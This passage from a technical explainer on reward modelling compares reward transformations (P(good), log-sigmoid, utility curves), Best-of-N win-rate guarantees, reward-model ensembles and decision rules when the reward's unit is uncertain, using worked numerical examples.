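The 67.0% result complicates the case for a curve because rescaling between a minimum and a maximum is, at any moment, a straight-line change. It mainly makes the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate of the raw reward. Some of the benefit of P(good) therefore probably comes from its smaller unit, and a fairer comparison would tune the penalty for every method, as Wang and colleagues did. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which already standardises its rewards.

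P(good) has a serious weakness with rare harms, because it levels off at the bottom as well as the top. If an ordinary answer has a learned reward of 0, a bad one −3 and a disastrous one −10, and the ordinary answer is the reference, their transformed rewards are 0.5, 0.047 and 0.00005. A system that maximises the average transformed reward would prefer a 90% chance of the disastrous answer and a 10% chance of the ordinary one to a certain bad answer, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 is more than 0.047. The log-sigmoid avoids this because it is nearly linear at low rewards.

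*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows a curve from economics, where each extra loaf of bread is worth less than the last. The best version replaced a harmlessness reward r with log(1 + r) when r was positive and 2r when it was negative, then added an untransformed helpfulness reward. A language model compared the resulting model with a baseline trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. The test can't separate the effect of the curve from that of doubling the penalty for harm, because the baseline had neither.

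This method assumes more about the scale than the log-sigmoid does. It uses the same threshold of zero for every prompt, though comparisons don't determine each prompt's offset, and it adds harmlessness points to helpfulness points as if they shared a unit. Doubling the learned harmlessness reward would turn log(1 + r) into log(1 + 2r), and no change in the penalty weight could undo that.

Wang and colleagues combine rewards by adding the logarithms of the probabilities that a response is good in each respect, instead of adding the raw rewards. If one response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, and another has chances of 45% and 99%, their summed raw rewards are equal. The transformed sum favours the first, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects. This method replaces the assumption of a common unit with two others, that the judgements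 are independent and that a failure of helpfulness matters as much as a failure of harmlessness.

### Guarantees that use only the order

A developer who only wants the best answer to a prompt doesn't need the reward to have a unit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a reward model by its pairwise error ε, the chance that it disagrees with the true reward about which of two typical responses is better. A tie in only one of the rewards counts as half an error. Multiplying the learned reward by any positive number leaves ε unchanged. The paper measures success by win rate, the chance that the selected response beats a random response from the original model.

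Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as common as it was, so it can make errors at most N times as common too. Up to a constant, Sriraman and Block bound the shortfall in win rate against any chosen target model by

N × ε × log(1/ε) + a coverage term

The coverage term is large when the target often gives responses that the original model rarely produces, and it shrinks as N grows. A developer therefore has to choose an N large enough to find good answers but small enough that errors don't dominate. No method that only samples and scores responses has a guarantee that is better by more than a logarithmic factor.

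They also propose a variant that picks at random from the top 1/m of the sampled responses. Its error term is m × ε, however many responses the developer samples. If ε is 0.5%, picking from the top 100 of 1,000 responses gives an error term of 5%, up to the constant, and so does picking from the top 1,000 of 10,000.

The drawback of win rate is that it ignores the size of each win or loss. An assistant that beats the original by 1 point in 90% of cases and loses by 20 points in the rest has a win rate of 90% and an average loss of 1.1 points. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss of expected reward. They question whether a true numerical reward exists if people only compare pairs. That is a fair challenge when pairwise comparisons are the only data, but people also choose between risks and pay for improvements, and those choices depend on how much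 better one outcome is than another.

Their guarantee holds for one prompt at a time. Averaging win rates over prompts would count an email and a contract equally, so the action with the 20% risk would score 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 and still look worthwhile.

### Ensembles and an uncertain unit

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The models tend to agree where they have data and differ elsewhere, so averaging lowers falsely high scores. If five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.9. In the two-room task, McKinney and colleagues found that with an ensemble of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging the networks' weights instead takes less compute to run, and it reached a win rate of 60.7% in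 the comparison by Fu and colleagues.

McKinney and colleagues normalised each model's scores separately before averaging, which assumes that equal spreads mean equal amounts of reward. Ensembles also can't correct errors that their members share. If every member learned a gap of 2 for both emails and contracts, the developer would see no disagreement between them and couldn't tell that the contract matters eight times as much.

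A developer could instead treat the unit as uncertain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the calibration of five methods for learning rewards from preferences, and PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the lowest error. But good calibration does not determine the unit, so any range for it has to come from other evidence.

Let k be the worth of a learned point on contracts divided by its worth on emails. Measured in learned email points, the action with a 20% risk is worth 2 − 0.4k, so it is worthwhile only if k is below 5. The true k is 8, so the action is not worthwhile.

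The result of averaging over k depends on which unit the developer holds fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 8 or 1/8, and the risk to the contract is 50%. In email points, the average k is about 4.06, so the action is worth 2 − 4.06 = −2.06. In contract points, an email point is worth 1/k, which also averages about 4.06, so the action is worth 8.12 − 1 = +7.12. The same beliefs give the action a negative value in one unit and a positive value in the other, so the developer has to decide which unit is common to all the possibilities before averaging.

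A more cautious rule, which doesn't require an average, is for the assistant to act without asking only if the action is worthwhile for every k in a plausible range. If k could be anything from 1/8 to 8, the assistant may risk the contract to improve the email only when the chance of spoiling the contract is below 12.5%, so at 20% it would ask a person first. This rule makes the assistant less useful because it has to ask more often. If k could be as high as 100, it would have to ask about any risk of 1% or more.
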